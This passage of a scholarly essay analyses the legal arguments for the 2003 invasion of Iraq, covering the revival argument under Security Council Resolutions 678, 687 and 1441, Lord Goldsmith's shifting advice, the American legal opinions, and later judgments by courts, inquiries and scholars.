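In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Michael Byers (2004), an international lawyer then at Duke University, argues that the Council's members chose language they knew could support arguments on both sides. He writes that they were "neither resolving nor papering over their differences", and he points to earlier cases. After the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, the English text of Resolution 242 called on Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict", while the French text referred to *the* occupied territories, and some governments would accept only one of the two versions. In 1975 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on the same day, one calling the Korean armistice indispensable to peace and the other treating it as an obstacle to a durable peace.

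Evidence the Iraq Inquiry later gathered largely confirms this for the main negotiators. Holmes said that "everybody knew that this was ambiguous", and that each government knew what it meant by the words. It is less clear that the elected members made the same bargain. Syria and Mexico spoke as though the text or the sponsors' assurances had settled the question. Even the British government had not worked out its position. Cathy Adams, a lawyer in Goldsmith's office, told the Inquiry that the government "didn't really know what it was voting for", because nobody had asked the attorney general for a definitive view before the vote.

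Byers also argues that the ambiguity was useful. In 2002 Bush had claimed a broad right to attack emerging threats before they became imminent. If the Council had adopted nothing, the United States might have invaded Iraq on that basis alone, and wide support for the invasion could have changed the law of self-defense for all states. An ambiguous resolution gave Washington a narrower argument, tied to Iraq and to the Council's decisions. In Byers's account, France and Russia could therefore accept the wording as "legal damage control", preserving the general rules while leaving the particular case of Iraq to politics. The resolution also brought the inspectors back, which delayed a war and left some chance of avoiding one.

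The main objection is that the ambiguity favored governments that thought Resolution 1441 permitted force. They could act on their reading, while governments that disagreed could only protest, and the United States or Britain could veto any resolution that condemned the attack or clarified the text. Greenstock's own account supports the objection. He told the Inquiry that, without a further Council resolution, the wording left the decision open to a member state, and he called the diplomacy "too clever for its own good". Byers concedes that powerful states have more influence over how a rule applies when the rule is vague.

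A stricter reading of resolutions would reduce this advantage. Jochen Frowein, a German international lawyer whom Byers quotes, argues that a state facing Council enforcement has not agreed to the text, so readers should not lightly assume that it limits the state's sovereignty. He concludes that force is lawful only if the Council has clearly authorized it. Under the rival approach, readers start from the Council's purpose and presume that the Council wants its demands enforced. Byers prefers the stricter approach but thinks the law had not settled on either. He associates the broader approach partly with Wood's writings, yet Wood advised two days before the vote that Resolution 1441 would not revive the old permission. Considering the Council's purpose therefore need not lead to the American conclusion.

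A drawback of Frowein's rule is that the United States would have had less reason to vote for an unclear text if everyone had to read it as a refusal. It might then have acted without a resolution, as Byers feared. It is hard to know how much the compromise protected the law of self-defense. As Mary Ellen O'Connell notes in ASIL's briefing, the United States invoked both the revived permission and self-defense against a future Iraqi threat in its letter to the Council of March 20, 2003. In its letter of the same day, Britain relied only on enforcing the Council's resolutions.

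## November 2002 to March 2003: how American and British lawyers relied on the 1990 permission

On March 17, 2003, Lord Goldsmith, the British attorney general, set out the government's legal case, the revival argument, in a written answer to Parliament of about three hundred words. Three days later, Britain and the United States wrote to the Council to report their invasion. As late as January 30, Goldsmith had advised Tony Blair that Britain needed a further Council decision before it could use force. American government lawyers had never thought a further decision was necessary. The two governments relied on the same three resolutions but disagreed about who could determine that Iraq was in breach.

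### The argument in nine steps

Goldsmith's *Legal basis for use of force against Iraq* relied on the "combined effect" of Resolutions 678, 687 and 1441. His argument is shortened here, with the main objection to each disputed step in brackets.

1. In Resolution 678 the Council permitted states to drive Iraq out of Kuwait by force and to restore peace and security in the area.
2. The Council then made Iraq's disarmament part of the ceasefire terms in Resolution 687, as a means of restoring that peace. The ceasefire suspended the permission to use force but did not end it. (Many lawyers think the permission ended in 1991.)
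3. A material breach of Resolution 687 revives the permission. (Even supporters disagreed about who may find the breach.)
4. In Resolution 1441 the Council determined that Iraq had been, and remained, in material breach.
5. It gave Iraq a final opportunity to comply and warned of serious consequences.
6. It also decided that any failure to comply and cooperate fully would be a further material breach.
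7. Iraq has plainly failed to comply. (The Council had made no such finding since November.)
8. The permission has therefore revived and continues today.
9. If the Council had intended to require a further decision, it would have written that into Resolution 1441. It required only a report and a discussion. (Mexico, Syria and the Foreign Office's own lawyers read the text differently.)

Steps 4 to 6 follow Resolution 1441 closely, but they omit OP4's statement that a further breach would go to the Council "for assessment". Goldsmith had argued in January that those words "must mean something". Step 9 is an argument from silence, and the same reasoning supports the opposite conclusion about as well, since the Council could also have expressly authorized force if it had intended to permit it.

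Step 1 is also narrower than the American version. Resolution 678 permitted force both to implement "all subsequent relevant resolutions" and to restore peace. American lawyers used both purposes and counted the ceasefire resolution among the "subsequent" ones. Goldsmith used only the second, to which he connected disarmament. His choice avoided the less plausible reading of OP2, but it made the British case depend entirely on the vaguest phrase in that paragraph.

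### Who may find a breach?

The Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that gives the president authoritative legal advice, set out the American view most fully in *Authority of the President Under Domestic and International Law* (2002), an opinion of October 23 for the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales. The office conceded that no clear rule of international law covers when a state may suspend a ceasefire that the Council has set. It therefore treated the ceasefire as an agreement among Iraq, Kuwait and the coalition, and borrowed the treaty rule on material breach. It thought the United States could "ascertain for itself" whether a breach had occurred, because that was "an objective fact". Michael Matheson, a State Department lawyer, had used the same phrase in 1998.

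The office listed American precedents to show that states behave this way. President Ulysses Grant suspended an extradition clause in 1876 after Britain released two fugitives. In 1973 the United States stopped clearing mines under its peace agreement with North Vietnam, and in 1986 it suspended its security obligations to New Zealand in a quarrel over nuclear ships. In each case the United States stopped doing something that a treaty had obliged it to do, but the other party's breach did not give it a right to attack.

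The office also drew on the law of armistices. In a footnote, it even relied on Article 36 of the Hague Regulations, which allows a party to resume fighting after a warning, even if the other side has not breached the armistice. Under that rule, Iraq's record on disarmament would not matter.

Its best evidence that the permission had survived was Resolution 949 of October 1994, in which the Council reaffirmed Resolution 678, "in particular paragraph 2". Paragraph 2 contains the permission, so the reaffirmation is hard to reconcile with the view that the permission ended with the ceasefire. But the reaffirmation is in the preamble, and nothing in its wording suggests that a single government could decide when to act on the permission.

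John Yoo of the Office of Legal Counsel, who later defended the war as a professor, signed a second opinion on November 8, the day the Council adopted Resolution 1441. In *Effect of a Recent United Nations Security Council Resolution* (2002), he advised that the new resolution changed nothing. The United States could suspend the ceasefire "at any time" because of Iraq's past breaches, without waiting for the Council meeting promised in OP12. That same day, John Negroponte assured the Council that the resolution had no hidden triggers. Both statements could be true if the trigger lay in the older resolutions, but it is hard to believe that Syria or Mexico understood the assurance that way.

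Yoo's main argument was that the permission continued because the Council had neither terminated it expressly, as it had in Bosnia, nor set a time limit in advance, as it had in Rwanda. He also had a good answer to the point that the preamble to Resolution 1441 used the past tense, recalling that Resolution 678 "authorized" force. The Council had also used the past tense for the duties it "imposed" in Resolution 687, and nobody doubted that Iraq still had to obey those. Yoo's general rule about termination is less convincing, because it implies that states may still use the 1950 permission for Korea, which he recorded in an appendix "does not appear to have been terminated". His rule also made the reverse veto as strong as it could be.

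Two State Department lawyers, Taft and Buchwald (2003), defended the same position after the invasion in *Preemption, Iraq, and International Law*. They point out that the word "cease-fire" itself implies that one side need not keep it if the other violates it. They also quote the letter that the United States sent the Council on the day Desert Fox began in 1998. In it, the United States argued that the Council had found similar Iraqi conduct to be a breach before and "need not state these conclusions on each occasion". Taft and Buchwald also hold that any government could report a breach under Resolution 1441, since Article 35 of the Charter lets any member bring a dispute to the Council.

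Their most useful evidence comes from newspaper reports of October 2002, in which French officials called the phrase "material breach" a "hidden trigger". The reports show that France knew how Washington would use the phrase when it later voted for a text that contained it. By November, though, France had obtained a final opportunity for Iraq and a promise that the Council would meet, so its vote is weak evidence that it had accepted the trigger.

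Britain rejected the American view that individual states could decide whether Iraq was in breach. In his advice of March 7, Attorney-General Goldsmith told Blair that he knew of no other state that supported it. British law officers had long agreed with Fleischhauer's 1992 opinion that only the Council could find a breach. Britain therefore needed Resolution 1441 to contain such a finding, while the United States did not.

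| Question | Washington | London |
|---|---|---|
| Who may find a material breach? | Individual states, because breach is an objective fact | Only the Council |
| Was there a right to use force before Resolution 1441? | Yes | No |
| What did Resolution 1441 have to do? | Leave the existing right alone | Supply the Council's finding |

Goldsmith concluded that the same resolution could not permit an American war while forbidding a British one. If OP12 required a further decision by the Council, it bound the United States as well.

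### Goldsmith's warnings, November to January

Goldsmith first gave his view on November 11, three days after the vote on Resolution 1441. According to the Iraq Inquiry, he telephoned Jonathan Powell, Blair's chief of staff, because he was rumored to be optimistic about going to war without a second resolution. He told Powell he was "not at all optimistic" and offered to give advice at once. Powell replied that this was a question for the longer term and suggested a meeting before Christmas. Goldsmith repeated his doubts to Jack Straw, the foreign secretary, the next day. On November 14, at a Cabinet meeting Goldsmith did not attend, Straw said that a key aspect of the resolution was that Britain could act without a second one.

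On December 9, Michael Wood, the Foreign Office's legal adviser, sent the formal request for advice, which British lawyers call instructions. It set out two readings of Resolution 1441. Under the first, the Council still had to decide whether to permit force. Under the second, it had already given conditional permission, which would take effect once Iraq failed its final opportunity and the Council had discussed the failure. Wood firmly believed the first reading, but his letter did not say so. He later testified that Straw had let him send it only if he left out his own opinion and made clear that nobody needed an answer yet.

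Cathy Adams, a lawyer in Goldsmith's office, saw that his answer might depend on whether he asked which reading was better or whether someone could reasonably argue for the second. She thought the first reading was better, and that the second was probably about as strong as the case for bombing Iraq in December 1998. She also reminded him that he was uncomfortable relying on a "respectable argument" to advise that a war was lawful.

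At a meeting on December 19, Blair's officials told Goldsmith again that they were not yet asking for advice, but they agreed that he would give Blair a draft. He did so on January 14. In the draft he accepted the revival argument in principle but concluded that the Council still had to act. Everyone agreed that a trivial failure by Iraq would not justify war, so somebody had to judge whether a failure was serious, and the words "for assessment" suggested that this was the Council's job. If the Council only had to hold a discussion, its role would be a "procedural formality", and a war could go ahead even if most members opposed it. Goldsmith left the government some room by accepting that the Council could express its decision in a statement by its president instead of a resolution.

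Blair had been telling interviewers and Parliament that Britain might act if another country cast an "unreasonable" veto. Goldsmith rejected this in his draft advice, writing that the Charter sets no test of reasonableness for a veto and that a vetoed resolution would leave Britain without permission to act. Blair repeated his position in the House of Commons the next day. Years later he accepted that it was inconsistent with the advice and said he had been making a political point.

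The Cabinet discussed Iraq on January 16. Blair had received the draft two days earlier, and Goldsmith attended the meeting. Blair did not mention the draft or ask Goldsmith to speak, and he told ministers that they should not rule out war without a second resolution.

On January 23 Goldsmith met Jeremy Greenstock, the ambassador to the UN. Greenstock argued that France must have seen a difference between its "when assessed" wording for OP4 and the final text, because it had found that wording hard to give up in the negotiations. He also thought that Iraq could lose its final opportunity without any use of OP4, because the inspectors could report directly under OP11. Goldsmith replied that both routes led to OP12, under which the Council had to consider what peace and security required. But he asked whether the other members had known about the private exchanges during the negotiations. Greenstock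 said he had briefed the elected members during the drafting.

Before Blair met President Bush, Goldsmith offered to give him his considered view. A member of Blair's staff replied that it was not necessary before the weekend. Goldsmith wrote to Blair anyway on January 30, because he had heard that people thought Greenstock had persuaded him to change his view. He wrote that his view "remains that a further decision is required". Blair wrote "I just don't understand this" beside the paragraph. He later told the Iraq Inquiry that he could not see how a further decision could be necessary when Britain and the United States had expressly refused language requiring one. He did not tell Bush about the advice when they met the next day. He explained that raising legal doubts before he had to would have alarmed the Americans and encouraged Saddam Hussein.

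### Wood, Wilmshurst and Straw

The Foreign Office's lawyers were giving Straw the same warning in stronger terms. On January 23 Straw told Vice President Dick Cheney that Britain would be "ok" if it tried and failed to get a second resolution, as in the case of Kosovo. Wood wrote to Straw the next day that Kosovo was no precedent, because Britain had acted there to avert a humanitarian catastrophe and nobody had put a draft to the Council. He warned that using force without a further decision on Iraq "would amount to the crime of aggression".

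Straw answered on January 29, "I note your advice, but I do not accept it." He thought international law was an uncertain field, with no court to settle such questions, and that Resolution 678 and the events since then made a strong case for war. He wrote that when he was home secretary, his advisers had told him that even questions that seemed clear could have another honest and reasonable answer, and that this had repeatedly proved true. The following week, he told Goldsmith that government lawyers seemed to become more certain as the law became less certain.

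Goldsmith objected to the tone of this reply. He wrote to Straw that government lawyers must give the advice they believe is correct, and that a minister who disagreed could ask the attorney general for an opinion. In this case Straw had a line included in the request saying that no opinion was needed yet.

Wood and his deputy, Elizabeth Wilmshurst, rejected the argument about courts when they testified to the Iraq Inquiry in 2010. Wood said that a lawyer may reasonably suggest trying an argument if a judge will eventually rule on it, but that the government's lawyers have to be more scrupulous when no judge will, because the government's own decision then becomes the precedent. Their reasoning is persuasive, and Straw agreed that the absence of a court called for great care.

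Straw had a better point about consistency, since Wood had set out two readings for Goldsmith in December and then told Straw in January that there was no doubt. But Wood said the December letter was balanced because Straw had wanted it that way, while Straw testified that he had no input into what Wood wrote. Wilmshurst said that all the Foreign Office lawyers working on the question agreed with Wood. She resigned that March because she could not accept that the war was lawful.

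### Washington and the "reasonable case"

On February 6 Straw sent Goldsmith a long reply to the January draft. He argued that France, Russia and China had wanted a guaranteed second decision but had settled for more time, more reports and another discussion, and that Goldsmith's reading would give them the guarantee anyway.

Goldsmith heard the same history in Washington on February 10, from a group that included Gonzales, Condoleezza Rice and William Taft. The Americans told him that they would never have accepted a text that implied that a further decision was needed. They called the inspectors "reporters not assessors" and said that any Iraqi failure to cooperate was a material breach. They also thought that the Council had already held the discussion that OP12 required, when Colin Powell presented American evidence to it on February 5. On February 12, Adams produced a new draft in which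 Goldsmith accepted for the first time that "a reasonable case" existed for war without a second resolution.

His formal advice followed on March 7. He had become more receptive to the argument that the Council had made its finding in advance. In OP4 it had decided that any failure to cooperate fully would be a further material breach, so on this argument it did not need to meet again to decide the same thing. This let him keep the British rule that only the Council may find a breach. He still thought that a second resolution was the "safest legal course" and that a court "might well conclude" that Britain needed one.

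Goldsmith said he had moved from his January view because of information he had received about the negotiations and because of the American arguments. The resolution's text had not changed since January, when he wrote that the words of a resolution matter more than the negotiations behind it. In March he gave the negotiations more weight, though he admitted that he had "very little hard evidence" of what France had accepted, beyond a couple of telegrams and the Americans' word. Wood had warned in December that a court would probably not admit such records.

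Goldsmith attached conditions as well. The argument would hold only with "hard evidence" that Iraq had failed to cooperate, and the inspectors' views would be "highly significant". The objective had to be disarmament, not a change of government, though Britain could remove Saddam Hussein if disarmament required it. Goldsmith also listed ways the war might reach a court. The most likely was that the General Assembly would ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion, a request Britain and the United States could not veto.

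### The second resolution fails

Britain was already pushing for a second resolution in December, and on January 31 Bush agreed to support one to help Blair. The draft that Greenstock gave Negroponte on February 19 did not mention force. It only had the Council decide that Iraq had "failed to take the final opportunity". Goldsmith thought this was enough, because the final opportunity had suspended the effect of the Council's finding of breach, and a decision that Iraq had wasted it would lift the suspension and revive Resolution 678. So even with a second resolution, Britain would have gone to war under the 1990 permission.

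The United States, Britain and Spain could not find nine votes for their draft resolution, and France was expected to veto it. They withdrew it on March 17 without a vote. Frederic Kirgis, writing for ASIL, offered two readings of their attempt. The sponsors may have known that the older resolutions did not clearly permit the war, or they may have wanted political support without conceding that they legally needed a new resolution. Taft and Buchwald take the second view. They argue that a new resolution would have shown resolve, but that its absence "in no way diminished" what the Council had already authorized.

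That position is consistent for Washington, whose lawyers had said since October that they needed no further authorization. It is less convincing for Britain, whose attorney general had advised in January that a further decision was legally necessary. The failure could not change the meaning of Resolution 1441, but it showed that the Council had considered the situation and that the sponsors could not persuade enough members to find that Iraq had missed its last chance.

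### From "reasonable" to "better"

After a meeting on March 11, Admiral Michael Boyce, the head of the armed forces, asked Goldsmith whether the war would be lawful or unlawful, because a reasonable case that it was lawful was not enough for the people who would have to fight. Juliet Wheldon, the government's senior solicitor, asked the same question on behalf of the civil service. On March 13 Goldsmith concluded that the "better view" was that the 1990 permission had revived without a further resolution.

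Goldsmith later explained that troops and officials deserved a clearer answer than "a reasonable case". That fits the distinction Adams had drawn in December and explains why Goldsmith had to choose, but not why he chose as he did. Six days earlier he had thought a court might well reach the opposite conclusion, and no new text had appeared since.

Wilmshurst pointed to the timing of Goldsmith's advice. She told the Iraq Inquiry that officials had treated it as "an impediment that had to be got over" and had left it until large forces were in place. Calling the war unlawful at that stage, she said, would have given Saddam Hussein a huge public relations victory. Goldsmith denied that earlier advice would have helped, and he had shown in January that he would tell Blair unwelcome things without being asked. Still, a negative answer would have done far more damage in March than in November,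 and Blair's office had repeatedly told him that it did not need his advice yet.

Under the new view, the Council had decided in advance that noncompliance would be a breach, but somebody still had to find that Iraq had not complied. On March 14 Goldsmith's office wrote to Blair's private secretary, Matthew Rycroft, that this was "a judgment for the Prime Minister" and asked for confirmation. Rycroft replied the next day that it was Blair's "unequivocal view" that Iraq was in further material breach. He cited OP4 but not the inspectors' findings.

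Britain had maintained for years that only the Council could find a breach, but in the end it relied on a general finding the Council had made in November and on the prime minister's judgment that the facts fitted that finding. This still differed in theory from the American position, although in practice a national government had decided that the condition for war was met.

The Cabinet received Goldsmith's written answer on March 17 but not his advice of March 7, so ministers had no written account of the opposing arguments or of his doubts that a court would agree. The government kept that advice secret for two years. Goldsmith had marked it "Secret" and addressed it to the prime minister alone, according to the text the Guardian printed in April 2005 (Goldsmith 2005, *Full text*).

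Britain told the Council in a letter on March 20 that the aim of the war was to disarm Iraq, while the United States also claimed self-defense. The Congressional Research Service's *International Law and the Preemptive Use of Force Against Iraq* notes that Bush based this claim on the "nature and type of threat posed by Iraq". Goldsmith had told Blair on March 7 that international law gave no right to strike against dangers that were not imminent.

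Mary Ellen O'Connell asked in her addendum for ASIL when the ceasefire was supposed to have lapsed, since both governments had treated Resolution 687 as binding on Iraq until the eve of the invasion. Under the American theory, it could have lapsed on almost any day since Iraq's first serious breach in 1991. The British argued that the permission depended on Iraq having failed its final opportunity, a judgment formally recorded only in Rycroft's letter of March 15.

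## 2003 to 2016: how courts, inquiries and scholars judged the argument

No international court has ruled on whether the 2003 invasion of Iraq was lawful. The International Court of Justice can hear a case between states only if both accept its jurisdiction, and the General Assembly never asked it for an advisory opinion, which Lord Goldsmith had thought the most likely way for the war to reach a court. Academics, public inquiries and a few national judges did assess the revival argument, and most of those who reached a conclusion rejected it. They did not all reject the same part, and some parts are stronger than the argument's poor reputation suggests.

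### How lawyers read a Council resolution

Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention set out agreed rules for interpreting treaties. A reader starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and uses records of the negotiations mainly to confirm that meaning or resolve an ambiguity. States have never agreed on such rules for Council resolutions, so lawyers infer them from two advisory opinions and the writings of people who have worked on resolutions.

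The older opinion concerned Namibia, which South Africa refused to leave after the General Assembly ended its mandate to govern there. In 1970 the Council declared South Africa's presence illegal. Some argued that the Council had only urged other states to respond, without binding them. In *Namibia (S.W. Africa) (Advisory Opinion)* (1971), the International Court of Justice said that whether a resolution was binding depended on its terms, the discussions leading to it, the Charter provisions the Council invoked, and any other circumstances that helped to establish its legal consequences. The Court was deciding whether a resolution imposed duties, but lawyers use the same test to decide what a resolution permits.

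In *Unilateral Declaration of Independence (Advisory Opinion)* (2010), the International Court of Justice had to decide whether Kosovo's declaration of independence violated Resolution 1244, by which the Council had placed the territory under UN administration in 1999. The court accepted that the rules for interpreting treaties "may provide guidance" but explained why they are not enough for resolutions. A single body issues a resolution, after a vote, and can bind states that had no part in writing it. An interpreter may therefore also need to consider what members said when they adopted the text, other resolutions on the same issue, and the later practice of UN bodies and of the states affected.

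These differences matter for Resolution 1441 because 176 of the UN's 191 members in November 2002 had no vote on the text and no access to the private talks behind it. They could read the resolution and the public record of the meeting. Michael Wood made much the same point to the Iraq Inquiry when he objected to Goldsmith's reliance on private accounts of the negotiations.

In an influential 1998 article on the subject, Wood observed that diplomats often draft resolutions in haste and for political reasons, so fine differences in wording deserve less weight than in a treaty, and the political background and the Council's other resolutions deserve more. Christian Henderson (2010), in *An Assessment of the UK's Legal Justification for the Use of Force*, cites him on a narrower point, that the Council commonly recalls earlier resolutions in a preamble simply to supply context. This somewhat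 weakens arguments based on the preamble to Resolution 1441, where the Council recalled its 1990 authorization of force.

Neither opinion ranks these materials, so two careful lawyers can apply the same method and disagree. Henderson adds a principle that leaves less room for disagreement. A permanent member can veto a resolution, but has no more authority than any other member to say what an adopted resolution means. In his view, the members' shared understanding should prevail over the sponsors' private understanding.

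### Did the permission of 1990 cover disarmament?

American lawyers argued that Resolution 678 authorized force to disarm Iraq, because Resolution 687 was one of the "subsequent relevant resolutions" that states could enforce. Few specialists accept this. Henderson checked the debate of November 29, 1990, and found that no member had described Resolution 678 as applying to disarmament. Britain told the Council that there was "no ambiguity" about what the resolution required, which was that Iraq comply with Resolution 660 and withdraw all its forces.

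The argument is stronger when it rests on the aim of restoring peace and security "in the area". Christopher Greenwood, a British international lawyer who later became a judge of the International Court of Justice, was the best-known academic defender of the British position. He argued that the Council itself had decided in 1991 that peace in the region required Iraq to give up its weapons, so disarming Iraq served a purpose for which the Council had already permitted force. Henderson, who thought the war's legality doubtful at best, concedes that the wording allows this reading. The 1990 debate contains little support for it, but the disarmament terms had not yet been drafted, so members could hardly have discussed them.

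### Did it outlast the ceasefire?

The debate of April 3, 1991, is evidence against the revival argument. Henderson reports that the United States, the Soviet Union and Zaire called the ceasefire "permanent", France called it "proper", India called it "definitive", and Ivory Coast spoke of a "final settlement of the crisis". The American remark is the hardest to reconcile with the later argument, although a government can call a ceasefire permanent and still expect the other side to keep its terms.

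Akande, Milanovic and colleagues (2010), in *Submission to the Inquiry on the UK's Legal Justification*, regard Resolution 687 as the definitive peace envisaged in Resolution 686. Fry had argued almost the reverse, that Resolution 686 kept the authorization in force throughout. Colin Warbrick, one of the submission's 23 signatories, had written in 1991 that Resolution 687 set conditions for "suspending the authorisation". He may have changed his mind or thought that only the Council could lift the suspension.

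The same submission quotes Greenwood against the revival argument. In a 2008 handbook on the law of armed conflict, he wrote that the Charter had changed the old law of armistices, and that a state now breaks Article 2(4) if it resumes fighting after an open-ended ceasefire, unless the other side's behavior amounts to an armed attack or the threat of one. This seems to defeat the comparison with the Hague Regulations. But it doesn't contradict Greenwood's defense of the war, because he relied on the Council's permission, not on any right of the coalition's own.

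The Kosovo opinion, which defenders did not have in 2003, gives some support to John Yoo's general claim that Council decisions do not lapse merely because they are old. The judges held that Resolution 1244 was still in force almost nine years after its adoption, partly because it had no termination clause and the Council had never repealed it. But Resolution 1244 expressly provided that the UN presence would continue "unless the Security Council decides otherwise", and the Secretary-General was still reporting regularly to the Council. Resolution 678 has no such clause, and the army it authorized had gone home.

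It is still reasonable to think that the ceasefire only suspended the permission to use force. Fleischhauer, the UN's lawyer, thought so in 1992, and the Council reaffirmed the relevant paragraph in 1994. Lobel and Ratner wanted a lasting ceasefire to end any such permission automatically. That would be a sensible rule, but the Council had not adopted it by 1991.

### Does a breach bring the permission back?

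The United States answered that material breach is an objective fact that any state may determine for itself. Akande and colleagues object that this makes the Council a "passive spectator" of a war it once authorized, even after more than ten years.

Carl Gardner, a former government lawyer who had worked in Goldsmith's office after the invasion, gave the American view a better defense in January 2010 on his blog, Head of Legal. He points out that the Council defined in advance, in OP4 of Resolution 1441, what would count as a further material breach, so the only question left was whether those things had happened. He thinks the words "for assessment" are too slight to give the Council sole power to decide whether they had.

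*International Law Submission to the Iraq Inquiry* (Jimenez Kwast, Féliz and colleagues, 2010) responds to this kind of reasoning. Six graduate students wrote it for an Oxford legal program, supervised by Vaughan Lowe, then the university's professor of public international law. Even under the treaty rule that the revival argument borrows, a material breach does not suspend a treaty by itself. It gives the injured party a ground for suspension, and someone must then decide to suspend the treaty. The students argue that this decision belonged to the Council because the Council had imposed the ceasefire. They also note that the Council found Iraq in material breach in August 1991 and no state concluded from this that it could use force.

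The Namibia opinion supports critics of the British argument. After the Council had declared South Africa's presence in Namibia illegal, the judges held that any further measures were for the Council to determine, and that the UN's political bodies should decide their scope and "by whom they should be applied". The opinion doesn't refute the revival argument, because that case involved no earlier permission to use force. But it does show that finding a violation and choosing a remedy are separate decisions, while the British argument depended on the finding of a violation being enough.

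Boutros-Ghali publicly endorsed the January 1993 raids on Iraq, so Jimenez Kwast and colleagues go too far when they write that the UN never approved any of the strikes Britain cited, in 1993, 1998 and 2001. The 1993 raids remain the best precedent for the British theory. The December 1998 bombing is a much weaker one. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Goldsmith himself told Blair that earlier attorneys general had considered its legality "no more than reasonably arguable".

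Lowe had made the broader objection in a 2003 article, that it was unacceptable to launch a massive attack on another state based on inferences from what Resolution 1441 left out and from much older texts. Akande and colleagues likewise insist that a decision with such consequences for human life must be explicit, so that the governments on the Council take political responsibility for it. This is partly an argument about what the law ought to be. But the Charter's drafters gave the decision to a body that votes, and a rule requiring explicit permission follows naturally from that.

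### What Resolution 1441 added

Goldsmith changed his mind in February 2003 largely because American officials convinced him that they would never have accepted a duty to obtain another decision. Akande and colleagues find a logical gap in this reasoning, even assuming that the British version of revival is correct.

They accept that the American negotiators probably succeeded, and that Resolution 1441 is "essentially neutral" about any permission that already existed. The Council can plainly exclude unilateral action when it wants to. In its 2006 resolutions on Iran and North Korea, it underlined that "further decisions will be required" before additional measures, but Resolution 1441 contains no such statement.

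A neutral resolution, however, helps only a state that already has permission to use force, as Washington believed it had. On Goldsmith's theory, Britain needed Resolution 1441 to supply the Council's finding of breach. Keeping a restriction out of the resolution, as the Americans had done, could not supply that finding.

This is the best criticism of Goldsmith's reasoning because it applies even if both his theory and his account of the negotiations are right. His other argument, based on operative paragraph 4 of Resolution 1441, still required someone to determine that Iraq had failed to comply, and Blair did so.

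Jimenez Kwast and colleagues argue that because the Council neither granted permission in Resolution 1441 nor stated that a further decision was necessary, the Charter's general rule applies and states may not use force. They cite the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held that defects in international organization did not excuse Britain's minesweeping in Albanian waters. On this view, the ban still applies when the Council is deadlocked. They add that the Council was not really deadlocked in 2003, since its failure to act reflected opposition to the invasion.

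Their reasoning works well for Resolution 1441 and less well for Resolution 678. All sides accept that the Council authorized force in 1990 but disagree about whether that authorization had ended. A ban on unauthorized force doesn't settle when an authorization expires, so opponents also need the principle that exceptions to the ban should be read narrowly. Most international lawyers accept that principle, but Gardner prefers to read the resolutions in favor of enforcing disarmament. He argues that otherwise a government that defies the UN benefits from the Council's "culpable inaction".

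Some later opponents of the war had once accepted revival. Gardner notes that Elizabeth Wilmshurst agreed with the legal case for the 1998 bombing, although she told the Iraq Inquiry that she had come to think it "strained". For her, the wording of Resolution 1441 made the 2003 case different. Gardner reasonably takes this as a sign that the question was never one-sided. It also means that someone can accept revival in principle and still think the invasion unlawful.

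Henderson also points out that the heads of the two inspection bodies had orders to report any Iraqi failure immediately, but never reported a material breach or sent the Council an urgent report. Gardner replies that they never reported full compliance either, and that they had discovered missiles Iraq was not allowed to have. Both descriptions are accurate. Henderson concludes that the text alone might support a "reasonable case" for war, but that the speeches of November 8 count heavily against it.

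| Claim in the revival argument | How it has fared among specialists |
|---|---|
| Resolution 678 let states enforce any later resolution on Iraq | Most reject it |
| Restoring peace "in the area" could include disarming Iraq | Arguable from the text |
| The ceasefire suspended the permission without ending it | Arguable, and Fleischhauer accepted it |
| A breach found by the Council is enough to revive the permission | Most reject it, though January 1993 gives it some support |
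| A single government may find the breach | Very few accept it |
| Resolution 1441 required no further decision | Arguable from the text, but most reject it because of the debate |

The size of the majority against revival is hard to measure. Sixteen teachers of international law, including Lowe, argued in a letter published in the *Guardian* on March 7, 2003, that the war would be unlawful, and most of the 2010 submissions agreed. But opponents had more reason to write, so counting signatures proves little. Goldsmith's advice to Blair is better evidence. He wrote that the revival argument was "not widely accepted among academic commentators", and he had no motive to exaggerate the opposition to it.

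### What courts and inquiries decided

In a BBC interview in September 2004, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan was pressed on whether the war was illegal. He said that it was "not in conformity with the UN charter" and that from the Charter's point of view it was illegal. A Secretary-General cannot issue binding rulings on the Charter, and an interview is not a legal opinion, but anyone who cites Boutros-Ghali's 1993 remark in support of revival should give some weight to Annan's too. The two remarks are consistent, because the Council had found a breach days before the 1993 raids and did nothing comparable in March 2003.

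Germany's Federal Administrative Court came closest to ruling on the argument. In 2003, Army Major Florian Pfaff refused to work on a military software project because he feared it would help the war in Iraq, and a military court demoted him. On June 21, 2005, the Federal Administrative Court overturned the demotion, ruling that Germany's constitution protected his freedom of conscience.

The judges had to decide only whether Pfaff had a serious and sincere reason to refuse, not whether the war was lawful. They examined Resolutions 678, 687 and 1441, found that none of them authorized the invasion, and concluded that there were grave legal objections to the war. They had similar concerns about Germany's help, such as letting American aircraft use its airspace. The reasoning is thorough, but neither the United States nor Britain was there to defend itself, and the outcome rested on German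 constitutional law.

The Netherlands had supported the invasion politically but not militarily. In January 2010 a committee of inquiry under Willibrord Davids, a former president of the Dutch Supreme Court, reported on how the government had reached that decision. The committee concluded that the war had no sound mandate in international law, because the Council's resolutions of the 1990s did not provide one and nobody could reasonably read Resolution 1441 as letting individual states use force to make Iraq comply. This was the clearest official verdict in any country that had backed the war. The prime minister, Jan Peter Balkenende, at first resisted the committee's conclusion, then accepted that, with hindsight, the action had needed a better legal mandate.

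British judges refused to decide the question three times:

- In December 2002 the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament asked the High Court to declare that Resolution 1441 did not authorize war. The judges declined, because the resolution was not part of English law and a ruling could damage the country's foreign relations.
- In 2006 protesters who had broken into military bases argued that they were trying to prevent a crime of aggression. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that aggression was not a crime in English law, so it did not need to ask whether the invasion was one.
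- In 2008 the mothers of two soldiers killed in Iraq sought an inquiry into whether the government had taken proper legal advice. The House of Lords held that the right to life did not entitle them to one.

Lord Bingham, the senior judge in the two later cases, said in a lecture in November 2008, after he had retired, that he believed the Council had not authorized the invasion. If he was right, he said, the invasion was a serious violation of international law.

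The Iraq Inquiry, chaired by the retired civil servant John Chilcot, published its report in July 2016. The inquiry, which had no lawyers among its members, did not rule on whether the war was lawful, saying that only a properly constituted and internationally recognized court could do so. It did call the circumstances in which the government had settled the question "far from satisfactory".

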